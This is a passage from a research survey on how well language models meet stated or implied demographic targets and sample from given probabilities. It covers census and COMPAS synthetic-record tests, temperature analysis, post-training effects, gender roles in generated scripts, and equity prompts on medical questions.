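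For race, a model that made everyone White would have a TV of only 0.43, and Llama 3.3 did only slightly better when race was the only attribute. Qwen3 came close to the race target in the four-attribute test, with a TV of 0.07, but not in the race-only test. GPT-4o produced no Hispanic people in 1,000 calls and made a third of its people Asian, about five times the stated share. In the four-attribute test, four of the six models never produced anyone in the "other" category.

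Social stereotypes cannot be the whole explanation, because the coat colours also missed their target percentages. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green when each colour should have appeared about 14% of the time. The length of the text cannot explain the gender results either, because the required format put a gender label at the start of the answer, which made the choice nearly as simple as filling in a pronoun.

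These models performed far worse than Anthropic's largest model had after 50 steps of RLHF. Heavier post-training is a plausible reason, since it tends to concentrate probability on one answer, but the two experiments used different models and prompts. The models in the census test missed the stated percentages, but the test had no condition without percentages, so we can't tell whether stating them brought the output any closer to those figures.

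*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a condition with no instruction. In that condition, the output of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B had a distance of about 0.31 from an even gender split and 0.32 from an even race split. In three sets of results for prompts that the paper labels explicit, the distance ranged from 0.20 to 0.37 for gender and from 0.17 to 0.22 for race. Explicit prompts therefore still left sizeable errors, with race closer to its target than gender.

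### Constraints in prompts for synthetic records

Researchers have also added demographic constraints to prompts for synthetic records, which are invented rows of data used when real ones are private or scarce. A record often includes an outcome, such as whether a defendant reoffended. Balance can then mean either equal numbers from each group or equal outcomes between groups.

In a Cambridge master's thesis, *Mitigating and Assessing Bias and Fairness*, Subah (2024) tested six fairness prompts on GPT-4o mini, which the thesis mostly calls GPT-4o. Subah gave the model 40 real records from COMPAS, a US dataset of criminal defendants that notes whether each person reoffended within two years, and asked for 1,000 new ones, repeating this five times per prompt. Every fairness prompt asked for a uniform distribution of race, which with two groups means half African-American and half Caucasian,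 and added its own rule about outcomes. The table shows the average difference between the two groups in the share of people recorded as reoffending. In the real data, the difference was 13.5 percentage points.

| Rule in the prompt | Difference between groups |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3 points |
| Demographic parity: both races equally likely to be recorded as reoffending | 14.1 points |
| Equal opportunity: actual reoffenders of both races equally likely to be classified correctly | 7.9 points |
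| Equalized odds: the same, with equal rates of false alarms | 7.2 points |
| Causal: people with the same features get the same outcome | 7.2 points |
| Unawareness: outcomes do not depend on race | 3.7 points |
| Generic: treat all racial groups equitably | 3.2 points |

The demographic parity rule was the only one that did not reduce the difference, even though it describes exactly what the table measures. Its results varied a lot between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points, so the small increase over the prompt without a rule means little. Equal opportunity and equalized odds concern the errors of a classifier, and a set of records has no classifier. These two rules still cut the difference by almost half, which suggests that the model treated them as general requests for fairness and did not apply their definitions.

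The generic prompt's success is weak evidence for vague wording, because the prompt was the longest of the six and told the model to adjust the influence of race so that race would not affect outcomes. Its records also led to less accurate predictions. When Subah trained a decision tree, a simple prediction program, on records made without a fairness rule, it correctly predicted whether real defendants would reoffend about 61% of the time. When she used the generic prompt's records, it was right only 52% of the time, while predicting that nobody reoffends would be right about 53% of the time. Outcomes that are close to random show little difference between races, so some of the apparent fairness may be lost information. Subah argues, however, that the real records are themselves biased and that a fair model should disagree with some of them.

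An instruction can also ask for counts instead of percentages. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) told four open models to produce one record for each group in every call, for example one for each combination of two genders and two races. The model can meet this target by working through a short list, without making a random choice. The researchers used the instruction to keep group sizes roughly equal while they studied the effect of the example records in the prompt, not to test the instruction itself.

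Without that instruction, the mix of groups in the output followed the examples. As Recasens and colleagues raised the share of Black people in the examples, the share in the new records rose roughly in a straight line, and the effect was stronger with 80 examples than with 20. Even with equal group sizes, more of the women in the output had high incomes when more of the women in the examples did, while the men's incomes barely changed. Someone who asks for equal numbers but pastes in skewed examples may therefore get groups of equal size whose incomes are still skewed.

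Examples guide a model much less reliably when it has to infer the group from them. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o five school essays by students of one racial group and asked for new essays in the same style. The models first had to choose the students' race from five categories. Among the usable essays, both models had chosen the right category only about a third of the time. GPT-4 correctly identified the "others" category in only 6 of 860 cases.

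*A Note on Statistically Accurate Tabular Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) compared synthetic records of Californians with census figures for ethnicity by age. When the model filled in the table one cell at a time, with a separate request for each, nearly all of the state's ethnic variety disappeared. The paper's alternative is to ask the model for the percentages once and use ordinary software to draw each person's ethnic group from them.

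## Laboratory tests of sampling from a stated distribution

Researchers have tested models on options with no social meaning, such as letters, digits and coin flips, to look for a cause more general than stereotypes about people. Neutral options also make measurement easier, because when the answer is a single token, researchers can often read the model's probability for each option and tell whether the error exists before the random draw.

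### One answer in nearly every call

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o seven target distributions and made 200 separate calls for each at temperature 1. Every prompt stated the odds and asked for one outcome.

| Target | Stated shares | Calls with the commonest answer | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| A or B | 70–30 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 5 or 4 | 70–30 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 1 or 5, never 2, 3 or 4 | 50–50 | 100% | 0.50 |
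| Three options | 50–30–20 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Five uneven options | 40–30–15–10–5 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Five equal options | 20 each | 94% | 0.74 |

GPT-4o met only the target that required no randomness. When the prompt asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4, the model avoided 2, 3 and 4 but also never gave 5.

In a swap test, the stated odds determined which answer GPT-4o gave, but it gave that answer every time. It chose A over B in all 200 calls when the prompt gave no odds, and did the same when the prompt asked for 70% A. When the prompt asked for 30% A and 70% B, it chose B in all 200 calls. If a model handled gender this way, a request for 70% women could turn a set of biographies entirely about men into one entirely about women.

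GPT-4o also favoured some options when all should have been equally likely. It gave 42 in 78% of calls for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When the prompt ruled out 42, GPT-4o never gave it, but gave 37 in 52% of calls instead.

### How large the error is under complete collapse

Suppose a model gives the same option *k* in every call, and the target share of that option is *q*. The model overproduces *k* by 1 − *q*. It underproduces the remaining options by their combined share, which is also 1 − *q*. Total variation distance is half the sum of these errors:

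$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-q_k)+(1-q_k)\big] = 1-q_k$$

A collapsed model has the lowest TV when it chooses the option with the largest target share. Its TV is then one minus that share, which explains the values of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60 in GPT-4o's results. A higher TV means that the model mostly chose a less likely option.

With two groups, this kind of collapse gives its largest error, 0.5, when the target is parity, because the larger share is never below 50%. With *N* equal groups, the error is 1 − 1/*N*, or 0.75 for four racial groups. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) gives 1 − 1/*N* as the greatest possible distance from an even split.

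### Why a higher temperature does not restore the split

For two options with raw scores *z*, the odds at temperature *T* are

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{(z_A-z_B)/T}$$

To produce a 70–30 split, the gap between the model's scores for A and B, divided by the temperature, has to equal ln(7/3), or about 0.85. When the prompt asked for 70% A and 30% B, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 in GPT-4o. At temperature 1, the model would then choose B about once in 2.5 million calls. Producing the 70–30 split would require a temperature of 14.75/0.85, or about 17. At a temperature of 2, OpenAI's maximum, B would still appear only about once in 1,600 calls.

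No temperature can produce parity, because parity requires a gap of zero and raising the temperature only shrinks a positive gap. Even a 55–45 split would take a temperature of about 73.

Stating the odds was meant to produce variety, but it made the output less random. Without the stated odds, the gap between A and B was 6.50, which corresponds to one B in about 670 calls, and adding them widened it. On the target with five uneven options, the two leading options were tied without the instruction and more than 16 apart with it.

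A high temperature also flattens the probabilities of every other token in the answer. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature of Qwen3 models as high as 10. Higher settings brought the answers somewhat closer to the target distribution, but the answers still failed the statistical tests. At the extreme settings, the models often broke the required answer format.

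Some models are instead too random. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, when asked to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, gave heads a probability of 68%. Lowering the temperature would push that probability towards 100%, and raising it would still leave heads at least as likely as tails. Even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best temperature for each of 100 targets, they removed only 19% of the typical error beyond what chance produces.

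### Ten ways of asking

Jang and colleagues also tried to fix GPT-4o's sampling by changing the prompt. They tested ten prompts on five targets: a fair coin, a 70–30 choice between two options, and three distributions over five options. The table gives the average TV over the five targets.

| What the prompt asked for or added | Mean TV |
|---|---|
| One draw, with nothing added | 0.52 |
| One draw, after a report of the model's measured errors | 0.47 |
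| One draw, after an apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| One draw, with the errors described as those of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| One draw, with a warning about collapse | 0.52 |
| One draw, after 20 example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| One draw, after silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| One draw, by a written-out sampling procedure | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 answers in one call | 0.03 |
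| The distribution itself, written as probabilities | 0.03 |

None of the eight prompts for a single draw worked reliably. Only two of the 40 prompt-target combinations had a TV below 0.20. Silent reasoning brought the TV to 0.11 for the fair coin, and the warning about collapse brought it to 0.125 for the 70–30 choice. The same warning made two of the five-option targets worse, raising the TV for one from 0.60 to 0.78.

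In the written-out procedure, the model had to state a random number between 0 and 1 and then choose the option whose range contained it. For a 70–30 choice, any number below 0.7 means A. GPT-4o's numbers for this target all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time. It applied the rule correctly in all 200 calls, but its numbers were not random enough. On one of the five-option targets, the final answer also matched the stated number only 20% of the time.

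### Describing a distribution and writing a list

The success of written-out probabilities on stated targets is not surprising, because the model has little to do beyond copying figures from the prompt.

A test with survey questions provides better evidence, because the prompt did not contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different personas. The pooled answers had an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.46 from the real survey results. Asking the model for the distribution of Americans' answers in a single request reduced the average to 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where the model's descriptions were least accurate, they were closer to the survey results than the personas' answers were (0.34 against 0.49). GPT-4o could therefore report information about public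 opinion that its separate answers did not reflect.

Not every model can write out a distribution's probabilities accurately. When Arabi and colleagues asked their small Qwen model to do so for less familiar distributions, the median total variation distance was 0.71, as bad as for its draws.

Lists succeed for a different reason. GPT-4o reached the right proportions by arranging answers it could already see in the list. With a list of one item, GPT-4o's error returned to full size, 0.30 to 0.60 depending on the target. With two items, heads and tails were exactly balanced for the fair coin, and with five items every target had a TV of 0.20 or less. But GPT-4o wrote nearly the same sequence each time instead of a random one, alternating heads and tails for the coin and grouping repeated values for one of the uneven targets.

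The first item of a list is not a substitute for a random draw. Gu and colleagues found that the first values of repeated lists did not follow the target distribution. A user who requests lists of engineers but keeps only the first person from each may get the same imbalance as when requesting each engineer in a separate call.

### Post-training as a cause

Base models, which have only learned to continue text, are better at sampling than the versions that companies release for conversation. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, making 200 calls for each of five target distributions. The average total variation distance (TV) was higher for the instruction-tuned versions, at 0.34 against 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.45 against 0.20 for Mistral 7B and 0.54 against 0.20 for Qwen2.5 7B. On the fair coin, Llama's TV rose from 0.05 to 0.41.

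The base models were also unreliable samplers, since all three missed both uneven five-option targets. In one case post-training helped, cutting Llama's error on a 70–30 choice from 0.15 to 0.02, but it raised Mistral's error on the same choice from 0.03 to 0.30.

Ansari found the same direction of change without relying on samples. The study calculated each model's distribution directly by adding up its probabilities for the usual ways of writing each whole number from 1 to 30. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned version was further from an even spread. The distance from an even spread increased least in SmolLM2 1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260, and most in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.135 to 0.966, when the maximum possible is 0.967. The tuned Gemma gave the number 17 a probability that rounds to 100%.

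Gemma's base version gave 17 slightly less than an even share. Qwen3 1.7B's base version favoured 17, but its tuned version nearly always chose 15. Post-training concentrated the probabilities in every pair of base and tuned models, but the base model's preferences did not predict which answers it would favour after tuning. The software settings were not responsible, since top-p sampling, the common practice of discarding the least likely tokens before the draw, added a median of only 0.035 to the TV.

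Base and tuned models usually need different prompts, which could explain part of the gap, so Jang and colleagues also varied the model while keeping the prompt the same. The researchers subtracted the base model's weights, or parameters, from the tuned model's and added a fraction α of the difference back to the base:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

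At α = 0 this is the base model, at α = 1 it is the tuned model, and at α = 1.25 it extrapolates past the tuned model. The table gives the average TV over five targets.

| α | OLMo-2 7B, fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5 7B, full post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The error grew almost steadily with the size of the update. Qwen's average probability for its most likely answer also rose, from 59% at α = 0 to 95% at α = 1.25. The prompt never changed, so the change in weights must have caused both increases.

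The error also rose at every stage of OLMo-2's post-training. It was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training alone did not raise the error in Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on a large amount of further text, mostly code, without instruction tuning. Its error was 0.17, slightly below the base model's 0.20.

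Jang and colleagues point out that post-training usually scores each answer by itself, which makes repeating the best answer the optimal strategy. If answer *i* has probability *p* and earns an average reward *r*, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

This sum is largest when all the probability is on the answer with the highest reward. If two answers earn the same reward, every split between them scores equally well, so the reward does not preserve a 70–30 split. However, this argument applies only to reinforcement learning, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Public descriptions of Mistral 7B mention only fine-tuning on examples, yet its sampling still became worse. The OLMo-2 stages build on one another, so they do not show how much each would do by itself.

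These findings may explain why Anthropic's largest model could follow stated pronoun percentages in 2023 while the models of 2026 mostly fail. The 2023 model had been through only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, so it may still have been close to a base model. This is an inference, since no experiment has run the pronoun test on base and tuned versions of a recent model. The 2023 model was also far larger than the base models in these tests, and it chose among a few pronouns in an existing sentence.

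### Even splits after written reasoning

Some tuned models split their answers evenly between two options. Misaki and Akiba tested five models with a plain prompt that stated the odds and told the model to think carefully before answering. They collected ten sets of 100 calls for each target. The table shows the average TV for four of the models. The nine-option target gave one option 36% and the other eight 8% each.

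| Model | 50–50 | 30–70 | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| *Always the likeliest option* | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| *Random number generator* | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

On the fair coin, QwQ-32B was as accurate as a random number generator, with both having a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.002 from the target. The fifth model, o4-mini-high, was also close to even, with a divergence of 0.003. DeepSeek-R1 did worse, with an average split of about 75–25, even though it is known for long reasoning.

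Almost all of this accuracy disappeared when the odds were uneven. On the 30–70 target, three of the four models in the table gave the more likely answer in nearly every call, and o4-mini-high was only slightly better, with a TV of 0.28. The contrast was sharpest in a small model, Qwen3-4B, which matched the fair coin as closely as the random number generator did but gave tails in all 1,000 calls when the target was 70% tails. An even split among three options was also harder than one between two, with a TV of 0.44 for QwQ-32B and 0.34 for DeepSeek-V3.

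One possible explanation is that reasoning leads the model to pick whichever answer is easier to justify. When the stated odds are 30–70, that is always the likelier option. Neither option is easier to justify at 50–50, so small random differences in the wording of the reasoning can determine the answer. GPT-4o's swap test and the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before its patient vignettes are consistent with this explanation, but no one has tested it directly.

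Results for a fair coin also depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o's TV was 0.17 in Misaki and Akiba's test, but it ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 across the eight single-draw prompts that Jang and colleagues tried. A good result with one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model can produce parity in general.

### Newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated the plain request on five more recent models. The table gives the TV for each target. The second column shows the error of a model that always chooses the most likely option.

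| Target | Complete collapse | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 70–30 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Five equal options | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 40–10–0–10–40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 50–20–10–10–10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

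Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time on four of the five targets, and it answered 47 in all 200 calls for a random number from 1 to 100. GPT-5.4 varied much more. Its most common number, 73, appeared in only 11% of calls, though its results for a fair coin split about 70–30. Gemini 3 Flash split the fair coin nearly evenly but chose the likelier option almost every time when the target was 70–30. All five models succeeded on every target when they wrote a list of 20 answers, with a total variation distance (TV) of at most 0.05.

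Later Gemini models failed a more practical test. Gu and colleagues told three of them to act as a security guard and choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, and almost never chose the other two, giving a TV of about 0.50. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose its least-inspected server in 0.1% of calls. A model that treated four racial groups this way could leave one or more of them out of its output.

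The order of the options can also change the result. When Gu and colleagues listed five directions as "left, right, up, down, fire", the model favoured "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front, it favoured "left" and "right". A prompt for "half women, half men" might therefore produce a different split from one for "half men, half women", although this test did not include genders.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 standard statistical distributions. With 1,000 separate calls per distribution, ten of the 11 models failed on all 15. Models did somewhat better when they produced the samples as a list, with a median pass rate of 7% and a best of 40%. The test was strict enough that, with 1,000 draws, a model asked for 70% of one outcome would fail if it produced less than about 66% or more than about 74%. Most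 users would consider a result just outside that range close enough.

Calling the model more times reduces chance variation and so gives a more precise estimate of its bias, but it does not bring the model's probabilities any closer to the target.

### From option labels to people

A biography differs from a coin flip because its text offers many places for variation to enter. Suppose the model writes an opening *c* before it reaches the name or pronoun that determines gender. The overall share of women is an average over all the openings:

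$$P(\text{woman}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{woman}\mid c)$$

If 60% of the engineers' biographies open in a design studio and always continue with a woman, while 40% open in a steel mill and always continue with a man, the set is 60% women even though each opening determines the gender. Long texts can therefore look more balanced than single-token tests would suggest. But the mix depends on how often the model uses each opening, and nothing ties that to the percentages in the prompt.

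In the survey experiment, varying the text around the choice did not produce accurate proportions. The personas differed in race, sex, age, education, income and party, yet their pooled answers were far from the public's. Jang and colleagues ran 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each, and for 57 of them the model gave the same answer every time. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not help, as the average TV was 0.48, compared with 0.46 before.

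Some models give little variety even when the question is open-ended. The same researchers asked four small open models for details such as an occupation, with no list of options and no target distribution. They measured the entropy of 200 answers, which can be converted into the number of equally common answers that would give the same spread. For occupations, this number was about 46 for Llama 3.1 8B, six for OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3-8B, and two for Qwen2.5 7B. They did not test long-form answers, so it is still unknown how far this lack of variety extends to full biographies or patient cases.

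The census test in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* is the closest link between the laboratory results and demographic instructions. The four models that wrote almost exclusively about women may have treated the larger group, women at 50.5%, as the right answer, as GPT-4o did with A and B. But this would not explain why GPT-4o wrote mostly about men in the census test. Many models also favour women by default when they invent workers, which could also explain the four models' results. Repeating the test with 50.5% men would help to separate these explanations.

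## Experiments with instructions that give no figures

Kazemi and colleagues, a team led by World Bank researchers, ran the fullest test of implicit instructions. They compared three wordings and used a survey of local people as the benchmark.

### Stories and scripts in four countries

The survey covered 695 adults: 260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. Kazemi and colleagues asked them who usually does each of 22 things in their country. Twelve were occupations, such as engineer and cook, and ten were household activities, such as grocery shopping and caring for elderly relatives. Answers ranged from "almost always done by men", scored −2, to "almost always done by women", scored +2. The American sample was small, but its scores for the 12 occupations correlated at 0.95 with labour statistics.

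The eight models were GPT-5.1, four general-purpose open models and three models adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. Each model answered the survey questions directly and also wrote scripts and other media about a person in each role. The direct answers followed local opinion closely, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. The average role was 44% male in the direct answers but 66% male in the scripts, based on a rough conversion to percentages that treats "most often done by men" as exactly 75% male.

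The shift varied a lot between roles. The table converts the published scores for all eight models in the same way.

| Role | Male share, direct answers | Male share, scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 21% | 74% |
| Playing with children | 17% | 63% |
| Caring for the elderly | 11% | 43% |
| Secretary | 27% | 37% |
| Doctor | 70% | 58% |
| Engineer | 82% | 76% |
| Legislator | 86% | 67% |

Fifteen of the 22 roles had more men in the scripts than in the direct answers, and seven had fewer. The share of men in the scripts also varied with the language of the prompt, averaging 84% in Hindi, 72% in Yoruba and 62% in Swahili, but about 50% in Hausa and 51% in English. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that the models learned the male skew from film and television, where about three-quarters of characters are men.

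### Balance, realism and no male default

Kazemi and colleagues then added one instruction at a time to the script prompts. Asking for balance and asking the model not to default to a male protagonist both reduced the male skew, but by so much that the output had too many women. This happened in every model except UlizaLlama3, which its developers had adapted for Kenya with conversations mostly involving pregnant women and new mothers.

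In GPT-5.1, the correlation between the scripts and the local survey was 0.45 without an instruction, −0.22 with the request for balance and −0.09 with the request to avoid a male default. A low correlation is not in itself a failure when the user wants parity, because a model that made every role half female would no longer follow local opinion at all. The overshoot is the clearer fault. If GPT-5.1 had responded to the balance request by adding the same number of women to every role, the correlation would have stayed about the same. Because it turned negative, the model must have made its largest changes in the roles that local people associate with men, until those roles had slightly more women than the others.

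The instruction to match real demographics avoided the overshoot but did not reliably improve the results. The change in correlation ranged from −0.19 to +0.01 across the eight models. The survey is a fairer benchmark for this instruction than for the other two, although it records people's beliefs about who does a role, which can differ from who actually does it. Lack of knowledge probably does not explain the null result, since the same models described local patterns well when asked directly. Similarly, in the survey experiment by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o described public opinion more accurately than its personas reproduced it.

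Three features of the design limit what these results show. The first is the temperature of 0.3, which makes the model choose its more probable options even more often. If a single sampled word determines the protagonist's gender, raising the model's probability of "she" from 40% to 60% raises the share of scripts about women from 21% to 79% at that setting. A modest change in the model's probabilities can therefore look like a large overshoot.

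The instruction test probably ran in English, because it rotated through all four nationalities, and only the English prompts did that in the main experiment. English scripts had almost no male skew on average, so the instructions may have had little to correct.

Finally, the test had no placebo, meaning an added sentence unrelated to gender. Kazemi and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate the effect of asking about gender from the effect of adding any instruction. Placebos had almost no effect in two other studies, described below, which suggests that the content of the instruction matters, though neither study involved scripts.

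### Guessing the target

Common words for fairness can refer to several targets. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found that GPT-4 defined "unbiased" differently on different occasions, including as diverse without stereotypes, respectful of cultures, demographically representative and religiously diverse. For engineers, "demographically representative" would mean about 15% women, while "without stereotypes" could mean mostly women.

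The researchers therefore avoided "fair" and "unbiased" and asked for "an equal and balanced proportion of ethnicities and genders" in each batch of 24 stories. That wording makes the gender split fairly clear, but it doesn't specify which ethnic groups to include. Equal shares would mean six stories each for four groups, or four each for six groups.

A model may also satisfy the wording of an instruction without changing what the user cares about. Cao and colleagues added a sentence to their prompt for 20 diverse user profiles, requesting diversity in gender, age, ethnicity, social background, abilities and region. None of their bias measures showed a statistically significant improvement. The measures concern links between attributes, such as gender and job, while the added sentence covers variety in each attribute separately. A list of ten male engineers and ten female nurses varies in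 both gender and occupation, but each person's gender still predicts their job. The extra sentence may also have added little because the original prompt already included a request for diversity.

### One correction for every job

Suppose a user wants half of the nurses and half of the engineers in a set of stories to be women. The model's default is 90% women for nurses and 20% for engineers. The user adds "do not default to men", and this multiplies the odds of a woman by *k* in every job. A share of *p* then becomes

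$$p' = \frac{kp}{1-p+kp}$$

The table uses *k* = 4. The last row uses a figure from the audit by van der Linden and colleagues, in which 78% of Gemini 2.5's engineers were women. The last two columns give the *k* needed for parity and the *k* needed to match the US workforce, where women are about 91% of nurses and 15% of engineers.

| Worker | Women before | Women after | *k* for parity | *k* for workforce |
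|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 97% | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Engineer | 20% | 50% | 4 | 0.7 |
| Engineer, Gemini 2.5 | 78% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.05 |

The correction brings the first model's engineers exactly to parity but moves the nurses further from it, and the share of women across the two jobs rises from 55% to 74%. Parity in both jobs would require more women among the engineers and more men among the nurses, so no single value of *k* can achieve it. If the user wanted workforce shares instead, the model was already close, and the instruction would make the results worse in both jobs.

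GPT-5.1's falling correlation shows that real models do not apply a constant factor. But a correction that mainly adds women has the same weakness in jobs where women are already the majority. A test with six wordings can show whether an instruction that mentions both genders avoids this problem.

### General and specific wordings

Chen, C R and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, built a test called OccuGender, which they later updated to cover newer models. It uses 20 jobs held mostly by women in the United States and 20 held mostly by men. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and Gemma 2, and recorded the probability of male words, female words and a third group they called "diverse", which includes "non-binary" and "they".

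They wrote six instructions, ordered from general to specific, and tested them on ten prompts. Five prompts asked outright for a worker's gender. The other five had the model continue a text such as "I recently met a plumber", which is closer to writing a story.

For the prompts of the second type, the table gives the average TV from equal thirds of male, female and diverse, calculated from the published shares for the two groups of jobs.

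| Instruction, shortened | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 1. Imagine a world with no gender bias | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 2. Do not think in gender stereotypes | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 3. Assume all genders are equally represented in all jobs | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 4. Remember that many people work in jobs associated with another gender | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 5. Use pronouns of all genders with equal likelihood | 0.23 | 0.37 |
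| 6. Assume equal representation and write about all genders with equal probability | 0.23 | 0.33 |

Only the last two instructions call for equal shares in the output, which makes them nearly explicit. For the others, equal thirds is only a shared standard for comparison. Pooling the results for 20 jobs may also hide larger errors within each job.

More specific wording helped the base models. In the tuned models, it often changed the output more without bringing it closer to equal shares, and the vaguest instruction did better than the two most specific ones. The main reason is that some tuned models collapsed onto neutral answers. Instruction 5 told the models to use all pronouns equally often, but the tuned Gemma 2 gave the diverse group a probability of at least 94% in both sets of jobs, and the tuned Mistral gave it at least 87%. This fits the laboratory finding that post-training makes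 models worse at sampling, although the tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma did not collapse this way.

Neutral answers are sometimes acceptable. C R Chen and colleagues deliberately do not specify an ideal, since some users want equal numbers of men and women and others want no assumption about gender. But a model that switches to "they" does not help a program that needs named characters with a stated gender.

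Instruction 4 tests wording that mentions both genders. It says that many women and non-binary people do jobs associated with men, and that many men and non-binary people do jobs associated with women. The table shows how the probabilities changed in the tuned models.

| Tuned model | Women in male-dominated jobs | Men in female-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5% → 45% | 2% → 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14% → 30% | 8% → 5% |
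| Llama 2 7B | 8% → 15% | 23% → 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19% → 49% | 9% → 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% → 45% | 8% → 4% |

Women's share of the answers rose for male-dominated jobs in all ten models, base and tuned. Men's share fell for female-dominated jobs in nine of the ten. Some of that fall came from a shift to neutral pronouns, but even among answers that were either male or female, men's share rose in only four models. The instruction was symmetrical, but the models responded mostly by adding women.

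When the prompt asked outright for a worker's gender, telling the tuned Gemma 7B to imagine a world with no gender bias reversed its bias for female-dominated jobs. The model had given "female" a probability of 80% for these jobs without the instruction, but gave "male" 84% with it. For male-dominated jobs, it still gave "male" more than 98% with the instruction.

### Correcting a skew that is not there

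Some defaults already favour women, and a model may not detect that no correction is needed. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked models whether answers to short questions were biased. Llama 2 7B Chat identified most of the biased answers, but it also labelled more than 90% of the unbiased ones as biased.

Medical questions offer a clean test, because the question already describes the patient and the model has no people to invent. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, gave 47 models 500 questions from each of four medical test sets. They asked every question in four versions:

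- the question alone
- the question with an irrelevant instruction, such as one about "aerodynamic shortcuts"
- the question with a neutral medical instruction of similar length, such as a reminder to avoid common diagnostic errors
- the question with a sentence about equity, such as a request to account for disparities affecting minorities

A second model then read all 376,000 answers and marked those that added a race, social situation or other demographic detail that was not in the question. The rate was 0.7% for the question alone and 33.1% with the equity sentence, and it rose in all 47 models. With the irrelevant instruction, the rate stayed at 0.7%. In the typical model, the rate with the equity sentence was 18 times the rate with the neutral medical instruction. These two placebos, a kind of control that the test of script instructions lacked, show that the equity content caused the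 change.

Of the additions, 91% were general statements about a population and did not alter the patient. About two thirds of the additions were accurate facts that left the answer unchanged. The model attached a new detail to the specific patient in 0.71% of all answers to the equity version, and in 2.4% of all answers the added material changed the chosen option, almost always to a wrong one. Overall accuracy fell by less than that, from 72.8% to 72.0%, so either some other answers must have improved or the second model counted too many changes.

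In one example, a 40-year-old woman had a painless swelling in the neck and symptoms of an overactive thyroid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis in the first three versions. With the equity sentence, it chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis after considering disease rates in "Black and Hispanic women", although the question gave no race.

The rate varied from 14% to 56% with the wording of the equity sentence. The four leading commercial models had the highest group average, 49%, and models specialised for medicine had the lowest, 19%. Mardian and Liu suggest that models treat the sentence as a request for content such as race and income, which writing about equity usually mentions. They did not test this explanation, but it would also fit the tendency of models to add women whenever an instruction mentions gender.

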